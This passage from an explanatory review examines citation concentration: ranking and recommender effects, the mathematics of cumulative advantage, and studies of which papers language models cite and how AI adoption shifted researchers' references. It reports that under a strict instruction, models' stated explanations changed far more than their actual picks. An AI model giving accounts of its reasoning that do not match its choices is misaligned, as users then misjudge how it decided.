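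The NBER responded to the first version of the Feenberg study by shuffling the list separately for every subscriber. UCLA Faculty Association's *Random Publications* (2015) reprints its announcement, and Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias* quotes the NBER's president as saying that each paper would now appear first for roughly the same number of people. This is fairer to authors but may do little for readers. Dietrich had pointed out that people cite a paper for a reason, so the papers lower down must include some that readers should have cited but overlooked. Shuffling changes which papers each person misses but leaves the total about the same. Haque and Ginsparg add that it might hurt readers, because authors who aimed for the top were good judges of their own work. Early astrophysics submissions had a median of 20 citations,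 compared with 9 for the rest.

### How heavily search tools count citations

A daily list gives a paper one chance to be seen, whereas a search engine that ranks by citation count may show the same paper first for years to everyone who types similar words. Google Scholar describes its ranking method in a single sentence, which lists the full text, the place of publication, the authors, and "how often and how recently" others have cited the document. A similar sentence in Google Scholar (2007) did not mention recency. Neither version gives the weight of each factor.

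Outsiders have tried to work out how Google Scholar ranks papers by comparing the order of its search results with a ranking by citations alone. Beel and Gipp (2009), in *Google Scholar’s Ranking Algorithm*, concluded that citation counts carried the most weight of any factor. A larger test in 2019 used 25 common single words and 25 two-word phrases, with up to 1,000 results for each. It measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. When all the searches were pooled by taking the median at each position, the correlation with the citation ranking was 0.97 for single words and 0.72 for phrases. It was 0.99 for phrases that had to appear in the title.

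Pooling the searches makes citations look more decisive than they are in any one search. In single-word searches, the median correlation between citation count and rank was 0.68. For phrases without the title restriction it was only 0.20, and the results varied widely. A search for "data mining" returned papers nearly in citation order (0.82), while the order for "response time" was almost unrelated to citations (−0.07). Someone who searches for a broad topic in Google Scholar will probably see its most cited papers first. The tests provide weaker evidence about the long, specific queries a researcher might use to find out whether anyone has tried a particular experiment.

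In the same test, Scopus showed no sign of using citations to rank results. Neither did Web of Science, another subscription database, except for a few days in May 2019, when its results closely followed citation counts. The company behind it was presumably testing a new ranking, although its help pages still described the old one. Ai2 has been more open about Semantic Scholar, its free search engine for papers. In 2020 it released the code for a ranking model whose inputs include a paper's citation count and age.

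AI tools built on a search engine can inherit its ranking. Google (2025) says that Scholar Labs splits a question into topics, searches Scholar for each, and then evaluates the results. Tay reports that the tool evaluates at most the top 300 results. If these searches use Scholar's ordinary ranking, citation counts affect which papers the tool evaluates.

### The mathematics of cumulative advantage

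In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton described how scientists who already have credit receive more of it. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned this idea into a model in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In the model, a paper's chance of receiving each new citation is proportional to the number it already has. Under this rule, an uncited paper could never be cited, so Price counted publication itself as a first citation.

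Suppose two equally good papers, A and B, start with one citation each. When A has a citations and B has b, the next one goes to A with probability a/(a + b). A gets the next three citations with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. A gets two and then B gets one with probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. B's citation is equally likely to come first, second or third, so the probability of a two-to-one result for A is 3 × 1/12 = 1/4. By symmetry, the two results that favor B also have a probability of 1/4 each.

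This holds for any number of citations. After n more of them, a particular sequence in which A gets k has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two shows that A gets k of the n citations with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. When the papers have 100 citations between them, a 99 to 1 split in A's favor is exactly as likely as a 50 to 50 split, and there is about a one in five chance that one of the papers has at least 90. If each reader tossed a coin to choose which paper to cite, a split that uneven would almost never happen.

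Luck matters most at the start. Once A leads by 60 to 40, its expected share stays at 60%, and its actual share is unlikely to move far from that. A proportional rule therefore preserves an early lead but does not, on average, enlarge it.

The outcome changes if the leader gains more than its proportional share. Suppose the probabilities depend on the squares of the counts, so that A gets the next citation with probability a²/(a² + b²). One paper will then receive every citation from some point on. To see why, suppose the wait for a paper's next citation is random and exponentially distributed, with an average of 1/k² for a paper with k citations. The chance that A's citation comes first is then exactly a²/(a² + b²). The average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64, so a paper would collect infinitely many citations in a finite time. One of the two papers does so first,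 and the other's count stays at whatever it was at that moment. Under the proportional rule, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so both papers keep gaining citations. Any power above 1 has the same effect as the square.

A ranking can produce this kind of excess reward. Haque and Ginsparg cite an analysis of web search logs in which the chance of a click was proportional to r^−1.63, where r is the result's position. At that rate, the second result gets 32% as many clicks as the first. In a list of 100, the first result gets 47% of all clicks and the first ten get 87%. The table applies the ratio between the first two results to papers A and B, assuming that the search engine puts the more cited paper first and that papers gain citations in proportion to their clicks.

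| What decides the next citation | Leader's chance at 60–40 | Leader's chance at 90–10 | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation count | 60% | 90% | Any split |
| Citation count squared | 69% | 99% | One paper gets every later citation |
| Position in the ranking | 76% | 76% | About 76–24 |
| Citation count and position | 82% | 97% | Leader's share approaches 100% |

In the third row, readers choose only by position. The ranking gives one paper a lasting lead, but that paper can't get every citation because some people always open the second result. In the last row, readers already cite in proportion to the citation counts, and the ranking also triples the leader's odds. The leader's chance of getting the next citation is always higher than its current share, so its share keeps growing.

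A better paper that is ranked lower doesn't necessarily catch up. Suppose paper A is ranked above paper B, position alone decides which paper people open, and they are twice as likely to cite B as A once they have opened it. A still gets 61% of new citations and stays first. B could expect to catch up only if people were more than three times as likely to cite it once they had opened it.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how luck affects which songs become popular. They offered 48 songs by unknown bands to more than 14,000 people on a website. Some participants saw no information about popularity, while the others saw how often people in their own group had downloaded each song. There were eight such groups, kept separate so popularity could develop independently in each. Popularity was more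 unequal in these groups than among participants who saw no download counts, and different songs did well in each group. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the songs in order of downloads. Success still depended partly on quality, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

Researchers can observe only one citation history, so the evidence on citations is less direct. Sidney Redner found in *Citation Statistics from 110 Years of Physical Review* (2005) that papers gained new citations at a rate close to proportional to the number they already had. Golosovsky and Solomon (2012) followed about 40,000 physics papers and estimated that the rate grew as the existing count raised to a power of 1.25 to 1.3, which is high enough to produce runaway winners in the simple model. But good papers would gain citations faster than poor ones even if nobody looked at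 citation counts, so neither estimate isolates the effect of the count. Real papers also age, and new ones keep appearing, which limits how long runaway growth can last. The long-run citation trends described earlier mostly show no growing concentration across articles, which is hard to reconcile with a strong runaway effect throughout science.

### Recommendations that widen and converge

A recommender system suggests items without a search, often because similar people chose them. Readers can discover things this way that they would never have looked for. But Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, used a model and simulations to show that recommenders can introduce each customer to new products without increasing variety overall, because they can send everyone to the same ones. Common recommenders rely on past sales, so they have little basis for suggesting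 a product that few people have bought.

In a simple version of the mechanism, two products are equally appealing, and customers would split evenly between them without recommendations. Half of all purchases follow a recommendation, and the system always recommends the current bestseller. The bestseller gets all of those purchases and half of the others, so its share settles at 75%. Chance determines which product becomes the bestseller.

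Companies retrain recommenders on users' behavior, which is partly a response to earlier recommendations. Retraining can therefore treat the effects of those recommendations as evidence of users' tastes. In the simulations in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018), repeated retraining made users' choices more alike than their preferences justified, without making users better off.

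*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) found much the same pattern among real customers, using a field experiment in which a North American retailer randomly showed recommendations to some of its more than one million visitors. Sales became more concentrated across the store, although the variety of an individual's purchases sometimes rose. Sales of obscure products rose, but sales of popular ones rose more, so the obscure products lost market share. If citations behave this way, recommendations could bring new readers to a little-known paper even as its share of the field's attention falls.

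Recommendations can also have the opposite effect. Holtz and colleagues' *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes an experiment on about 900,000 Spotify users. Some users received podcast recommendations based on their own listening, and others saw the podcasts most popular with people like them. Personal recommendations narrowed the range of podcasts the average user listened to by about 12% but widened the range across all users by about 6%. Much of the difference from the retailer arises because Spotify was replacing shared lists of hits, which vary less from user to user than almost any personal recommendations. Haque and Ginsparg had proposed personal ordering for arXiv on similar grounds, so that an accident of position could no longer direct a whole field to the same paper.

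There is much less evidence about recommenders for research papers. Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Position Bias in Recommender Systems for Digital Libraries*, studied ten million recommendations in a social science library and a reference manager, some of them shuffled. The first position received 53% more clicks in the library, and 87% more in the reference manager, than it would have if position made no difference. So position affects what people open there too, but clicks do not show what they later cited or whether readers as a group became more alike.

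The claim that recommendations widen individual reading while making a field converge therefore rests mostly on evidence from shops, entertainment and simulations. Scientists differ from shoppers in ways that could make convergence weaker or stronger. A researcher can gain by finding a useful paper that rivals have missed, whereas a shopper gains little from buying something obscure. But reviewers expect authors to cite the well-known papers on a topic, while shoppers are under no such pressure to buy bestsellers. Haque and Ginsparg also point to a difference in motives, because a store may earn more by steering customers toward popular items, whereas a scholarly site that concentrates attention on fewer papers can do a disservice to authors and readers.

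## Which papers language models choose to cite

A language model that writes a literature review tends to cite papers that are already well known. This may be because it recalls famous papers best from its training, because it responds to signs of prestige shown beside each paper (such as a journal's name or a citation count), or because it favors certain kinds of content. The remedy depends on the reason. Searching a database makes up for poor recall, and a developer can hide signs of prestige, but neither step would change a preference for certain content.

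### References from memory

Asking a model for references without letting it search can show which papers it has memorized. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o this way in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They gave it the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 published papers, and asked for as many relevant references as each paper had. Of the roughly 275,000 references it produced, 43% matched a real publication. About 90% of these matches were among the 10% most cited works from their field and year, and more than 60% were in the top 1%. The papers' own reference lists also leaned toward highly cited work, but their share in the top 1% was less than half as large.

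Counting only the references that exist could exaggerate this skew. If a model garbles its references to little-known papers and gets the famous ones right, the garbled ones count as invented and drop out of the comparison. To allow for this, Algaba and colleagues compared the existing references GPT-4o gave for each paper with the same number of that paper's own most cited references. GPT-4o's references still had more citations.

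Models garble references to obscure papers more often than references to well-known ones. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Niimi then scored how closely each reference to a real paper resembled the true record, with 1 as a near-perfect match. The score rose by about 0.2 for every tenfold increase in the paper's citations. Niimi estimates that accuracy starts to climb at around 90 citations and levels off near 1,200, beyond which GPT-4.1 reproduces the record almost word for word. A sample of 100 references from one field is too small and narrow to locate those thresholds precisely. The overall pattern makes sense, though, because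 a famous paper's title and author names appear in thousands of reference lists and web pages, and so recur often in the training data.

The same process can explain invented references. When Niimi asked about a marketing technique, GPT-4.1 produced a plausible reference that combined author names from one real study, part of another's title and the name of a real journal.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited ten models from seven companies, asking each for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Depending on the model, the median real reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, while the median for papers in these fields is between 50 and 100. Human authors also cite papers that are more cited than average, so this comparison overstates how much the models contribute to the skew. Between 77% and 92% of the real references were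 free to read, compared with 50% to 55% of published research. Free papers are probably more common in training text.

Naser classed between 11.4% and 56.8% of each model's references as invented, but these rates depend on how closely a reference must match a real paper to count as real. Many of the references classed as invented were near matches to real papers, and 71 of a sample of 75 near matches turned out to be genuine. If near matches count as real, the rates fall to between 9% and 24%. All ten models invented more references when asked for recent work than for foundational work, which fits the explanation from training text. No model gave references unless the prompt asked for them.

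The two most accurate models in the audit, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, also had the most highly cited references and gave fewer references per answer. Some of their accuracy may therefore come from citing mostly famous papers. If so, reducing invented references could worsen the skew toward those papers. Naser recommends a popular safeguard, which is to prompt several models and keep the references they have in common. Only 16.5% of the titles that just one model produced matched a real paper, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more models produced. But this filter probably also removes obscure real papers, because models are most likely to overlap on papers they can all reproduce from training.

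In other ways, references that models suggest from memory are less skewed than human ones. GPT-4o suggested fewer self-citations than the human lists contained, and the real papers it suggested were about as close to each paper's topic as the actual references. Using the same kind of data, *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased* (Mobini, Holst and colleagues) found that the citation links among GPT-4o's references looked much like those in human lists, but that the text of titles and abstracts was a better clue to which lists came from a model.

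### Prestige in the search results

A model with a search tool doesn't have to remember papers, but search results usually list authors, venues and citation counts. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether these details change which paper a model recommends. They wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics. For each question, they gave eight models a list of ten candidate papers and asked each model to recommend one. In the first version of the lists, every paper had its true details. In the second, they swapped the details of high-prestige and low-prestige papers but left the titles and abstracts in place. In the third, they gave mid-prestige papers inflated citation counts and elite venues and institutions.

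The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations. Some would have changed anyway, because the models ran on their default settings, which allow different answers to the same prompt. Each group's share of the recommended papers is better evidence, since random variation should leave those shares about the same.

| Papers by original prestige | Share of candidates | Share of recommendations, true details | Share of recommendations, swapped details |
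|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

Swapping the details removed nearly all of the top papers' lead, even though their titles and abstracts stayed the same, so better content alone can't explain that lead. Content still had some effect. If the details had decided everything, the low-prestige papers would have taken over the lead, but they rose only to their fair share.

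Inflating the details of middling papers had less effect. It changed 21.7% of the recommendations, and 68.2% of those changes were to a paper with a higher prestige score. Yet the models recommended the inflated papers only slightly more often than chance (27.1% versus 25.6%), and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended them a little less often than chance.

The swap changed 22% to 27% of the recommendations from the three commercial models (the two just named and Gemini 3 Flash) and 33% to 63% of those from five small models that anyone can download. For questions about the alignment of language models, it changed an average of 27.3% of recommendations across all eight models, one of the lowest rates among the 25 topics.

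In a pilot with three of the small models, the venue had the most influence on which papers the models chose to cite, followed by the authors' h-indices, which measure how many much-cited papers a researcher has written. The citation count had less than half the weight of the venue, and the authors' institutions had almost none. A tool that hid only the citation counts would probably leave most of the influence of these details in place.

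Telling a model to ignore prestige helps somewhat. With a strict instruction to judge papers only by their abstracts, the share of recommendations that changed after the swap fell from 44.2% to 31.4%, and some of the remaining changes are presumably ordinary variation. A milder instruction made little difference overall. It raised the rate by 3.9 percentage points for the three commercial models combined, but the rise was not statistically significant for any one of them. The instructions changed the models' explanations much more than their choices. Under the strict instruction, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, so a user who judged by the explanations would overestimate how well it worked.

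Authors' names can also affect which papers a model selects. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026) replaced the author names in the references of 660 articles with clearly male or clearly female English names, then asked four models to select the most relevant references. Each reference appeared under both kinds of name, so differences in content canceled out. GPT-4o chose papers with male names more often whenever one gender outnumbered the other in the list. Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku tended to favor whichever gender was in the majority. When the lists were evenly split, none of the models showed a detectable bias, which is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for male authors.

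These effects were small. Averaged across fields, the largest gap He found for GPT-4o amounted to selecting papers with male names about 9% more often. An instruction to treat all authors neutrally made little difference. He notes that removing the names is the easiest solution, but that people sometimes need them to choose references.

### Choosing among papers without names or citation counts

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the search ranking and signs of prestige, and found that different models still concentrated their citations on the same papers. This suggests that a model adds its own skew when it chooses among search results, although Algaba and colleagues had earlier expected tools that search a database to spread information much as previous search engines did.

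The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both obscure and famous work. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts, gave each paper an invented author and a random year, and hid the venues and citation counts. For each of 120 prompts, a program drew 30 papers at random, and the model wrote a short review or position piece that could cite at most ten of them. Each paper appeared about 30 times, each time with a different set of other papers. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic completed all 120 prompts.

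Some papers would be cited more than others by chance alone, so Alemohammad and colleagues compared each model with random selection. For every prompt, a program picked as many papers as the model had cited, at random from the same panel. The top tenth, or twelve papers, received 15.6% of the random picks, compared with the 10% they would have received if every paper had been picked equally often.

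| Measure | Indifferent choice | Eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations going to the top tenth of papers | 15.6% | 23.3% to 30.2% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.0091 | 0.0120 to 0.0157 |
| Number of equally cited papers with the same index | 110 | 64 to 83 |
| Papers with no citations at all | 0 | 2 to 20 |

The papers with no citations are especially hard to explain by luck. A model that chooses ten papers out of 30 at random has a 2/3 chance of leaving out any given paper, so the chance of leaving out the same paper 30 times in a row is (2/3)^30, or about one in 190,000. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cited 20 of the 120 papers. More capable models tended to concentrate their citations more, with exceptions.

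A single user might not notice any of this, because the citations vary between runs. When GPT-5 mini ran the same prompts again, only about seven of the ten citations in a typical bibliography stayed the same. But across all 120 prompts, it cited individual papers at nearly the same rates from one run to the next, with a correlation of 0.97. Because a model's citations can change this much when the prompt doesn't, there is also reason for caution about the 39.2% that Jinadu and colleagues reported.

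### A preference that different companies' models share

For each of eleven models, Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how far the citation rates of 120 papers differed from what they would be if the model had no preference among papers. The results were very similar across models, and a single pattern explained 68% to 73% of the variation, depending on the correction for noise. Which company had built a model made little difference. Correlations averaged 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. In 19% of the cases in which a paper appeared in a panel, none of the eleven models cited it, compared with about 1% expected if the models had chosen independently.

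Using several models only partly reduces the problem. Two bibliographies of ten papers, each drawn at random from the 120, share an average of 10 × 10/120, or about 0.83, papers. Two bibliographies that the same model wrote for different panels shared about 0.5 more papers than that. When Alemohammad and colleagues mixed all eleven models equally, this excess fell by only 28%.

Mixing models averages out only the preferences they don't share. If 70% of the strength of each model's preferences is common to all of them and 30% is its own, an equal mixture of L models keeps 0.70 + 0.30/L of the excess. For eleven models that is 73%, close to the 72% that remained in the experiment, and adding more models of the same kind could not bring it below 70%. The best possible mixture kept 55%, mainly because it used only the three models that concentrated their citations least. The best single model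 kept 60% on its own.

The models favored papers on core methods over papers on applications. "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" was among the most favored, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was among the least. Alemohammad and colleagues scored each title and abstract by counting words about methods, such as "teacher" and "student", and subtracting the number of words about applications, such as "speech" and "medical". The score correlated at 0.54 with the shared pattern. They devised this measure after the experiment, so it is only a rough description of what the models favor.

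Further tests gave stronger evidence that the models were responding to the text. When the researchers moved every title and abstract to a record with a different surname, year and position in the panel, GPT-5 mini's citations moved with the text. Rewording the abstracts without changing their meaning left its choices almost unchanged. Content accounted for about 90% of the variation in its citation rates. The invented surnames and random years, which had nothing to do with the papers, accounted for about 5%, most of it from the surnames.

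### When model-written papers join the pool

Researchers increasingly use models to write as well as to search, so later models will choose among papers that earlier ones helped to write. Alemohammad and colleagues simulated an extreme version of this. The 120 reviews and position pieces from each round joined the pool for the next round, and the panels remained random. By the last round, only one in twelve of the pool's 1,440 papers was real. The simulation used eight OpenAI and Google models. It dropped the Claude models because they could not keep to ten citations over many rounds.

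When a real paper appeared in a panel, its chance of being cited rose from 33% in the first round to an average of 63% in the last, and to 92% for the model with the strongest preference for real papers. But a panel in the last round contained only about 2.4 real papers, so real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to 15.6%, which was still nearly twice their share of the pool.

A constant preference for real papers can produce this rise. Suppose a model cites one paper out of three and is three times as likely to choose a real paper as a generated one. A real paper then has a 1 in 3 chance of being cited alongside two other real papers, a 3/7 (43%) chance alongside one real and one generated paper, and a 3/5 (60%) chance alongside two generated papers. To test this explanation, Alemohammad and colleagues compared how often the models cited the same real paper in different panels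 within a single round. All eight models cited it less often when the panel happened to contain more real papers, although for two of them the difference could have been chance. In the model with the largest effect, each additional real paper in the panel lowered a real paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points.

But competition can't explain the whole rise. In the second round, when half the pool was real, the models cited real and generated papers at almost the same rate. Papers from later rounds then received fewer citations than those from the first, so the remaining real papers also had weaker rivals as the experiment went on.

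The simulation also left out cumulative advantage, because a citation never made a paper more likely to appear in a later panel. In a real search engine that ranks by citations, the papers that multiple models tended to cite would become easier to find.

### Whether the shared preference is good judgment

Eight researchers who knew the field spread their citations more evenly than the models did when Alemohammad and colleagues gave them the same task. The comparison tested whether the models might agree because their choices are right. Papers on core methods are a sensible choice for a short, general review, and skilled human reviewers would presumably agree on some of them too. On the 53 prompts the experts completed, the top tenth of papers received 18.9% of the experts' citations, compared with 24.5% to 31.9% of the models'. Chance would have given 18.7%, a higher baseline than before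 because there were fewer prompts. The experts shared about three of their ten papers with each model they were compared to, which is also what chance would produce. They only had to select papers, while the models also had to write, but the models concentrated their citations about as much when they only had to produce a list.

The expert results don't show whether careful experts would agree with the models. One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, which meant looking through 1,230 entries. The other seven completed only twelve between them, though their choices were also close to chance. The experts' choices on one half of the prompts did not predict their choices on the other half. A person with firm views about which papers matter should have shown some consistency. Perhaps the experts looked for a varied set each time. They may also have had little reason to prefer any paper, since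 every prompt named the same broad topic and nearly all the papers were relevant to it. A tired annotator clicking almost at random would have produced the same result.

The models may also have recognized the papers. Hiding citation counts doesn't remove their influence if a model can identify a paper from its abstract, or has learned from its training text which ideas attract citations. Most of the 120 papers probably fall between Niimi's two thresholds, so a model could well have partly memorized them. Rewriting the abstracts doesn't rule this out, because the ideas are still recognizable.

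In the simulation with model-written papers, which no model could have seen in training, the average correlation between models' preferences was only 0.20, compared with 0.68 for real papers. Each model still had stable favorites among the generated papers, so agreement was possible. This suggests that much of the agreement on real papers comes from having learned the same literature. But the generated papers were all short reviews and position pieces on one topic, and they may have lacked the contrast between methods and applications on which the models agreed. If shared training is the main cause, then when models from two different companies pick the same paper, their choices are not independent evidence of its importance.

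The limit of ten citations also matters. In a trial without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were no more concentrated than chance. This is partly because, when a model cites 25 of 30 papers, even a paper it cites every time gets only 1.2 times the average. But if the models had kept leaving out the same few papers, the results should still have shown it. Apparently, the models cite nearly all the papers when they can, and favor the same ones only when the number of citations is limited. Asking a tool for a long list instead of a short summary might therefore avoid much of the effect, but many tools are far more restrictive by default. Primo Research Assistant, for example, uses five sources.

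Even a sound preference can do harm when everyone relies on it. If every review cites the ten best papers out of 30, each may be better, but all of them will omit the same applied papers. This matters little to someone who wants an introduction to knowledge distillation, but someone who plans to use it for 3D object detection might never learn that another group has already tried.

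## What researchers read and cite after adopting AI

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used records of what researchers read and cited in 2023 and 2024, and found that those who took up AI moved toward newer and slightly less-cited work. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six language models to fill the gaps. The models chose older papers than the human authors had, with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations. The contrast suggests that researchers who use AI don't simply accept the references that models prefer.

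### What readers opened after Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chat feature built on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues treated the release as a natural experiment because it was the first widely used AI search tool. They had records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, each with an identifier for the user and the site they came from.

They compared what people arriving from Bing opened before and after the release of Bing Chat, did the same for people arriving from Google, and treated the difference between the two changes as the effect of Bing Chat. This removes anything that affected both groups, such as a surge of new papers on language models. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 visits from Bing led to a book before the release and 130 did afterwards, while the number for Google rose from 100 to 103. The rise for Bing is 30%, but relative to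 Google it is 130/103 − 1, or about 26%.

The actual estimate for books was 26.3%. The documents Bing users opened also had fewer citations, and their median age fell by 0.18 years, or about two months. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that a language model can find relevant material deep inside a long text. arXiv mostly holds papers, though, so a large percentage rise in visits to books may amount to few extra visits.

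The comparison assumes that, without Bing Chat, the two groups would have changed in the same way. That could be wrong if people who like new tools moved to Bing and already had different reading tastes. The estimate is also probably too small, because it includes people who came from Bing but ignored the chat feature. If only one visit in five came through the chat and the rest were unaffected, chat users must have opened books at about 2.3 times the normal rate to raise the overall figure by 26.3%.

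### What authors cited

Kusumegi and colleagues also studied what researchers cite, using reference lists from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science and law). They had no record of who used AI, so they inferred it from abstracts. They asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared word frequencies in the two versions, and used the differences to estimate how closely later abstracts resembled the model's writing. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the first abstract that passed a threshold onward. They then compared how adopters' references changed after that date with how those of similar non-adopters changed over the same period.

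| Change after adoption | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to books | +14.1% | +7.8% | +2.5% | +11.9% |
| Median age of references | −0.44 years | −0.22 years | −0.42 years | −0.38 years |
| Average citations of the works cited | −4.3% | −0.8% | −0.9% | −2.3% |

The SSRN figures for books and for citations could easily be due to chance. The overall fall in the average citation count of cited works is small, and part of it may be because those works are newer and have had less time to gather citations. The average would also fall if an author cited the same five well-known papers as before and added three obscure ones, even though the well-known papers would lose no citations. The results are therefore good evidence that AI users did not shift toward the classics, but weaker evidence that they shifted away from them.

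An abstract can show that someone drafted with AI but not that they searched with it, though the two habits seem to go together. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, cite a survey of 816 scientists in which those who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as others to use it for further tasks, such as finding information. Authors who heavily edit a model's text go undetected and are counted as non-adopters, which probably makes the differences between adopters and non-adopters look smaller. Adopters also began posting 36% to 60% more preprints, depending on the server. If some of the extra papers were on newer topics, their references would be more recent whatever tool the author used.

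*LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2026) reports that the team counted only references it could confirm as real. This can't have changed the averages much. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that invented references made up less than 2% of all references on each of the three servers even in August 2025. The age of the data matters more, because they end in June 2024, before literature agents, and so describe researchers who had chatbots and early AI search.

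### Habits older than the tools

People who take up AI early may already have read differently from those who don't. In *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) followed 71,133 scientists who had published as first author every year from 2023 to September 2026. They predicted how many of each author's abstracts should show signs of AI, given the author's field, country, career stage and other characteristics. They then compared "low-signal" authors, whose abstracts showed fewer signs than predicted in both 2023–2024 and 2025–2026, with "high-signal" authors, whose abstracts showed at least as many as predicted in both periods. (The labels are simplifications of theirs.)

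Before 2023, high-signal authors' references averaged 9.75 years old and low-signal authors' averaged 10.50. By 2025–2026, the averages were 9.01 and 10.60, so nearly half of the later gap existed before these authors could have used ChatGPT much. Before 2023, low-signal authors also cited fewer subfields and more often cited papers they had cited before. The gap in repeat citations was 3.2 percentage points before 2023 and 8.0 in 2025–2026.

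These older differences would badly distort a simple comparison of AI-assisted papers with other papers. They distort Kusumegi and colleagues' results less, because comparing each group with its own past removes any constant difference between the groups, though not one that was already growing. Chen and colleagues' data also extend into the period of literature agents. The high-signal authors' references became younger. Most of this shift happened by 2023–2024, and the references have not returned to their earlier age.

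Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern among 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. Before 2023, scientists whose papers later showed strong signs of AI had worked in more fields than the others and had entered new fields more often. Both gaps then widened. Across all the scientists, 37.4% of references in 2025 were to work outside the citing paper's field, about 6% more than if the earlier trend had continued.

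*AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (Yan and Ni, 2026) gives a reason to distrust even comparisons between papers by the same author. Yan and Ni scored about two million papers from 2021 to 2024 for how much of the text looked AI-written, and measured how widely each paper's references were spread across 26 fields. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, an author's higher-scoring papers already drew on more fields than the same author's other papers. The score was presumably detecting a writing style common in broad papers. By 2024 the link was still positive, but only about a third as strong. One explanation is that much of the variation in scores now came from actual AI use, and that AI use has little connection with broad citing. If so, some of the variety in citations that other researchers associate with AI comes from how they detect AI use.

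### Longer and more varied reference lists

AI-assisted papers in health informatics cite more references, on more varied topics, than other recent papers in the field. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, using a classifier to identify AI-assisted papers among 69,209. But the AI-assisted papers themselves covered fewer topics, and their titles and abstracts were more typical of those topics. This could be a small example of individual diversity rising while collective diversity falls, with authors reading more widely but writing more similar papers. However, Feng and colleagues compared different authors, so the older habits that Chen and colleagues found could explain some of the difference.

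A longer reference list doesn't necessarily reflect wider reading, because some people write a sentence and then look for a paper to support it. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* includes a request from a user who stated a fact about hydroxyl groups and asked the tool for a citation. Someone who works this way can cite papers from many fields without learning much about any of them.

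In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, Fang and Evans (2025) used Kusumegi and colleagues' data on AI adoption to study isolated citations, in which an author cites a paper but none of its references and none of the papers that cite it. Isolated citations became more common after adoption, by 0.05 standard deviations on arXiv, 0.12 on bioRxiv and 0.08 on SSRN. Fang and Evans see them as a sign that a method or result has proved useful in a distant field. Authors do often cite this way when they use something from the cited paper, such as software. But they mention such a paper only 1.31 times on average, compared with 1.82 times for a paper they cite together with its background literature, so some isolated citations may add little to the citing paper.

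Reference lists were growing long before language models. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that the average number of references rose in all five disciplines studied. Growth recently sped up in the health and life sciences and seemed to level off in computer science and physics. Bekkerman and colleagues suggest this is because biomedical researchers have started using AI for literature reviews, while computer scientists and physicists started earlier. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with their own word counts, which show the strongest signs of language models in computer science after 2022, when the growth in references there was slowing.

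### What authors cite when they don't check

When authors accept a model's suggestions without looking them up, they can end up citing papers that don't exist. Zhao and colleagues, a team that includes four of the Kusumegi researchers, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They measured the share whose titles matched no known work and subtracted the share from before ChatGPT, which reflected ordinary errors. They estimated that papers in four large archives would contain 146,932 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, around the time Kusumegi and colleagues' data end.

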